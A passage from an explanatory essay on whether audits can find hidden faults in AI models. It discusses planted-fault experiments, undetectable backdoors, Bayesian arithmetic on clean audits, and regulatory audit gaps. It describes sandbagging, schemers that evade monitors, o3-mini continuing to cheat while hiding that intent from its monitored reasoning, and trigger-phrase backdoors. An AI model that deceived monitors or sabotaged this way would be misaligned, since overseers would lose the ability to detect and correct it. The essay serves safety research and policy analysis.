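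The formula can also be badly wrong about faults that the teams are able to catch, if some are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 faults. Both teams always find the 8 easiest. The first team has a 2 in 7 chance of finding each of the other 42, and the second has a 1 in 6 chance. On average the first team finds 8 + 12 = 20, the second finds 8 + 7 = 15, and they have 8 + 2 = 10 in common. These are the same results as before, but 25 faults remain instead of five.

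Audits find some faults much more often than others. Using plain chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found one planted behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 audits. It found another, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 17 of 64. When two auditors tend to find the same easy faults, their agreement makes the search look more complete than it is.

### Whether better tools will eventually find everything

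The best tool in AuditBench raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. This improvement does not show that further progress would let auditors find every fault.

The results of these experiments apply at most to the kind of fault that gets into them. Researchers have to think of a fault before planting it, and then show that it is really there. In the sandbagging game, a model counted as a sandbagger only if the researchers could make its score rise by at least ten points. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each of their planted behaviours with scenarios designed to bring it out. Every planted fault therefore already has a test that reveals it, and auditors who found them all would show only that they could rediscover faults other people already knew how to test for. A fault that no one knows how to demonstrate can't lower the auditors' score, because it is never included in the experiment.

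Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier, because a short round of extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. According to the sandbagging study, a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, which removes a clue that a natural sandbagger might leave in its written reasoning.

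Detection rates are still useful. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault like those in AuditBench, and an audit that catches 58% of such faults and raises no false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 4.5%. If the developer is instead worried about a secret loyalty, and uses the kind of black-box audit that caught none of them, the chance stays at 10%. How much a clean report should reassure a developer therefore depends on the audit's detection rate for the particular kind of fault in question.

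Progress in finding *unplanted* faults is harder to interpret than progress in finding planted ones. If a new auditing tool finds faults in a released model that every earlier tool missed, that is some reason to suspect that the new tool misses others. It would be more reassuring if several very different tools, used by auditors who were really trying, stopped finding new faults.

Even that wouldn't show that every fault is detectable, because no efficient tool could detect the backdoor in random Fourier features if the lattice assumption behind it holds. The backdoor is little evidence of how many faults auditors will miss in practice, but it is reason enough not to treat a rising success rate as progress towards a tool that catches everything.

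## Whether to treat undetectable faults as a real possibility

An audit cannot count faults that no auditor can detect, so anyone who thinks a model may have such a fault needs a reason that does not come from audits. Sceptics doubt that there is a good reason.

### Russell's teapot

In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it absurd to demand that people believe it for that reason. The burden of proof is on the person who makes the claim. A fault that no audit could find looks a lot like the teapot, because anyone who believes in it expects every audit to find nothing.

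Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett of Barnett and Thiergart.) A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be trying to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible, and they think the same of the theory that well-behaved models are hiding murderous aims. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's models, so that people can check it, rather than for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

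*Position* (2026), a paper on research into misaligned AI, argues that researchers who propose a mechanism should state at least one falsifiable prediction and one rival explanation they tried to rule out. It applies this standard to probes meant to detect an intention to deceive. In the test, a model only paraphrases or translates deceptive text, which is a harmless task. If the probe still flags deception, it may be reacting to the false statements rather than to any intention.

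Sceptics can add that the worry applies to every technology. A car's brakes might have a flaw that no inspection could find, and people drive anyway. The worry also seems useless as a guide to action. If a company tests a model for another year and finds nothing, an undetectable fault is as likely as before, so if that possibility justified waiting at first, it will always justify waiting.

### Rocks in space

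Sharlow argues in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism* that Russell's teapot is persuasive only because everyone already knows it is improbable. Teapots come from Earth, and as far as anyone knows nobody has launched one. If Russell had chosen an oblong rock with two craters instead, perhaps nobody would have seen that either, but space is full of rocks of all shapes, many of them oblong or cratered, so it would be surprising if none fitted the description. People judge the two cases differently because they know something about how teapots and rocks get into space.

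The same reasoning applies to the cookies. People have a lot of experience with coworkers, and very few coworkers poison anyone. So the sceptic is right that failing to disprove a fault is no reason to believe in it, but people can also estimate a fault's probability from knowing how such faults might arise.

Somebody could plant an undetectable fault deliberately. Cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors into certain kinds of model that, if their assumptions hold, no efficient auditor could detect. Their result doesn't show how often anyone does this. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says the company rates this risk as low because its training process makes it difficult to insert a capable backdoor unnoticed and few people would have a motive to do so. The summary describes this argument as unsatisfying. It is the right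 kind of argument, since it concerns how the fault would get there, but it does little to reassure someone who buys a model from a developer they don't know.

Faults can also go undetected without anyone hiding them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research on making their successors safe. Many of the tasks are hard to supervise and have no clear standard of success, so the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe, even though no agent had sabotaged the research.

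Strictly speaking, those errors are undetected rather than undetectable. So is Sharlow's rock, which a better telescope would find. Most of the evidence from experience is of this kind. But for a developer that has to decide this month with the auditors it has, a fault that nobody will find in time poses much the same risk as one that nobody could find.

The comparison with the teapot also fails because the teapot does nothing. A fault causes harm in some circumstances, so the claim that a model has one predicts something people could observe, though perhaps too late to help. If millions of people use a model for years without trouble, that is good evidence against faults that would often have caused visible harm by then.

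### Removing the faults that tests find

One argument for taking undetectable faults seriously is that developers select for them by removing the faults they find and leaving the rest.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* calculates how further training can make a schemer that evades detection more likely. A scheming monitor is a tool that checks for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. Suppose training produces an aligned model with probability a, a "weak schemer" (which the monitor catches) with probability w, or a "strong schemer" (which evades it) with probability s. If further training eliminates the weak schemers and does nothing else, the probability of a strong schemer becomes s/(a + s). With a at 30%, w at 60% and s at 10%, that probability rises from 10% to 25%.

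The probability of an aligned model also rises, from 30% to 75%, and the chance of getting a schemer of either kind falls from 70% to 25%. Something similar happens with the faults within one model. If it has 90 faults that testers can find and 10 that they can't, and the developer fixes 80 of the first kind, the share that testers can't find rises from 10% (10 of 100) to 50% (10 of 20). Filtering out or fixing the problems that testers can find makes undetectable faults a larger share of what remains, but it doesn't create any.

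Undetectable faults are a bigger problem if removing a detectable fault can turn it into an undetectable one, which depends on the developer's method. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

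Suppose the developer trains a model, runs the test at the end, throws the model away if it fails, and starts again with another idea. Of all the models trained this way, 9% are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

The developer could instead make passing the test part of training. In this example, every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, so a small change to the weights is enough to make it pass. The post guesses that the chance of alignment then stays at about 10%, but acknowledges that this can't be derived mathematically.

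Throwing models away also has limits. The ideas may succeed or fail together, and if none of them works, trying another won't help. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

There is some evidence that training against a monitor can hide a fault. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalised its o3-mini model when its written reasoning expressed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is a small-scale example of the selection argument, but OpenAI could still see the cheating itself, so the fault was harder to detect but not undetectable.

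In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) hypothesizes that a model's propensities generally change faster than its capabilities, so a model caught misbehaving would tend to lose the inclination to misbehave before it learns to hide it better. The hypothesis comes from a proposal for an experiment, and Clymer didn't present it as a finding.

The disagreement is about how well the training generalises. Let R be the factor by which training against the monitor improves the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The probability of a strong schemer after training is then s/(s + Ra), which is lower than s only if R is greater than 1 + w/a. In the example with 60% weak schemers, R would have to be more than 3. If weak schemers made up only 9% of possible models and aligned ones 90%, R would only have to be more than 1.1. Training against the monitor is therefore more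 dangerous the more often separate training runs produce models that the monitor catches.

Nobody knows what R is. The post suggests estimating it by training against some monitors and checking the result with others, but a commenter doubts that developers have enough monitors with independent errors. The commenter would avoid training against monitors by default, because doing so makes them useless for measurement. The author replies that some faults, such as frequent sandbagging, do little harm each time, and that seeing the same failure repeatedly isn't very useful.

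*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) studies selection over many generations of simulated models, where passing alignment tests helps a model reproduce. The researchers tried improving alignment, changing the tests over time and letting beliefs mutate. Only the combination of all three reduced deception and increased the models' true value without lowering their fitness. They didn't test the measures in pairs, and the simulated models are far simpler than real ones, but the result is a reason to be wary of using the same tests in every generation.

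### What a clean audit leaves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has no serious fault, a 9% chance that it has one its auditors could detect, and a 1% chance that it has one they couldn't. The auditors then run an audit that catches 90% of detectable faults and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing.

Before the audit, three outcomes were compatible with a clean result:

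- no fault, with probability 90%
- a detectable fault that the audit misses, with probability 0.9%
- an undetectable fault, with probability 1%

These add up to 91.9%. The chance that the model has a fault is now 1.9/91.9, or about 2.1%, down from 10%. Slightly more than half of that chance comes from undetectable faults. A perfect audit would have left a chance of 1/91, or about 1.1%, which no further auditing could reduce.

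The table shows what happens if the developer starts with a different probability of an undetectable fault, keeping the 9% for detectable ones.

| Undetectable fault, at the start | Any fault, before the audit | Any fault, after a clean audit that catches 90% | Any fault, after a clean perfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.01% | 0.99% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 11.9% | 11.0% |

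In the first row, improving the audit is well worthwhile, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults it could have caught. In the last row, a perfect audit is hardly better than a good one. A clean audit doesn't change the odds of an undetectable fault versus no fault. In the middle row, those odds are 1 to 90 both before and after the audit. Two people who disagree about those odds will therefore disagree just as much after reading the auditors' report.

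How the developer responds to earlier findings also matters. Suppose it first trains the model against its audit, and half of any detectable faults disappear while the other half become undetectable. The chance of an undetectable fault rises to 5.5%, and a clean audit doesn't change it. If all of them become undetectable, the model always passes the audit but still has a 10% chance of a fault.

Audits can still provide indirect evidence of undetectable faults. If the same flaws in training produce both kinds, a developer that keeps finding detectable faults in its models should also raise its estimate of undetectable ones. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives this as a reason to keep some weak schemers for study.

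### Who has to defend the starting number

Barnett and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever claims the danger is large. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, puts it on whoever claims a model is safe, because the worst failures might be irreversible. Navaie wants people to examine every safety claim as though it were false, and to demand stronger evidence where a failure would be worse. Commercial aviation, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose that figure for AI, which lacks aviation's failure records and well-defined ways of failing.

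Neither rule determines the probability. An estimate of 0.01% is a claim about what training produces, just as an estimate of 10% is, and each needs a justification. High stakes are a reason to care about a small probability, but they don't make it larger.

People can act on the possibility of an undetectable fault by weighing the expected loss against the gain from using the model. Suppose a hospital would gain $5 million from using a model that has passed a perfect audit. The model has a 1.1% chance of having an undetectable fault, which would certainly cost the hospital $100 million. The expected loss is $1.1 million, so the hospital should use the model. If the fault would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $110 million and the hospital shouldn't use it. The hospital can make either decision without a test that rules out the fault. The objection that worrying about undetectable faults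 would block every release forever succeeds only against people who treat any possibility of a fault as decisive. Arvan's argument can easily lead to that mistake.

Anthropic has in effect accepted that it has to defend the probability it starts from. Its February 2026 risk report begins the argument that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage with a prior expectation, based on how training works and how earlier models turned out. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If they lack that ability, finding no evidence of serious misalignment is a reason to think there is none.

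This argument is reasonable for weak models but becomes less so as models improve. It also covers only faults that a model has to work at hiding. A model that inserts a security hole when it reads a secret phrase doesn't need to be able to outwit its overseers. According to the summary, after the Hugging Face hacking incident Anthropic became less confident in a supporting claim that severe misalignment is unlikely without deliberate training and would be easy to spot.

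### Precautions that don't depend on finding the fault

People who disagree about the starting number can still agree to claim only what the evidence supports. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a developer can state in it which dangers it covers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claimed strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less against harms from a single action. Caroline Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's admission that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on tests somebody built. Barnett and Thiergart suggest reading evaluations as showing the latest point at which a developer must act, and they reject the idea that it is safe to wait until then.

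A developer can also offer evidence about how it trained the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers its monitoring of training environments and data, and the risk of "Goodharting", where optimising for a measure makes it a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. Such evidence bears directly on the starting number, which more tests of the finished model can't do. A record of which monitors the developer kept out of training would be especially useful, because a clean result means much less on a test the model was trained to pass.

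Limits on where people use a model reduce the damage from undetected faults. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check can do less harm than the same model controlling a power station, whatever faults it has. In some simple models, developers can even disable a backdoor without detecting it.

The last precaution is to watch for harm after release and fix what appears. Barnett and colleagues think this is how cars and planes became safe, and how language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They reject the idea that developers will get only one try with superintelligence, because there is a large middle ground between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of that middle ground, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily conquer the world. They think developers would see and correct problems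 while AIs were in that range.

This is a good answer for faults whose first harms are small, visible and traceable to the model. It doesn't help much with a backdoor, because the attacker chooses when to trigger it and would do best to wait until the model controls something valuable. It also doesn't help with a model that could itself choose to wait until then.

### Laws that ask for more than auditors can check

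In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that lawmakers are demanding more than auditors can verify. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, they compared the model access that the evidence it accepts seems to require with the access that outside auditors routinely get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

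Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or put limits on its bias, but can't show that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, since a model could hide either during testing. They call a safety claim "fragile" if nobody independent can reproduce the check or if the evidence isn't of a kind that could support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true.

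They rate California's SB-53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, among the worst cases. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB-1047, that would have required third parties to assess safety. SB-53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports. They rate Singapore's AI Verify best because most of its criteria are specific enough to test.

The ratings involve a lot of judgment. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the others. They also distinguish what satisfies a law from what an auditor could verify. A company can often comply by documenting its own assessment, so a law may demand less than its language suggests, and a regulator would be mistaken to treat compliance as proof of safety.

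One objection to demanding certainty is that if developers had to prove their models contained no hidden faults, no large model could pass, including one that would save lives in hospitals. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a milder version, in which good behavioural tests and safety cases give regulators probabilities they can act on, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. They accept this for narrow, testable claims but not for hidden objectives, because aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways and within limits set by physics. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests could establish the safety of a general-purpose system and wants, instead of certificates, claims that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Clinical trials also improve medicine even though they can't cover every patient.

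Putting the whole burden on the government has the opposite problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block an AI system. If officials had to demonstrate a specific fault before acting, they could never act on an undetectable one, however likely it was. A law can avoid both extremes by making precautions depend on what the model could do if it were faulty. For instance, a regulator could require tighter limits on a model that runs a power grid, and no one would have to show that the model is faulty or fault-free.

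Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of evidence from inside models. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the network thought to cause the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent auditor would repeat all three inside sealed hardware, to keep the weights secret, and publish the result even if the checks failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller versions of the experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models.

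The trial would make some claims much easier to check. But it covers only claims that an auditor can score on a prepared set of cases, and nobody can prepare cases for a hidden objective that no one has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu say if the trial can't make this kind of evidence reproducible, lawmakers should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.
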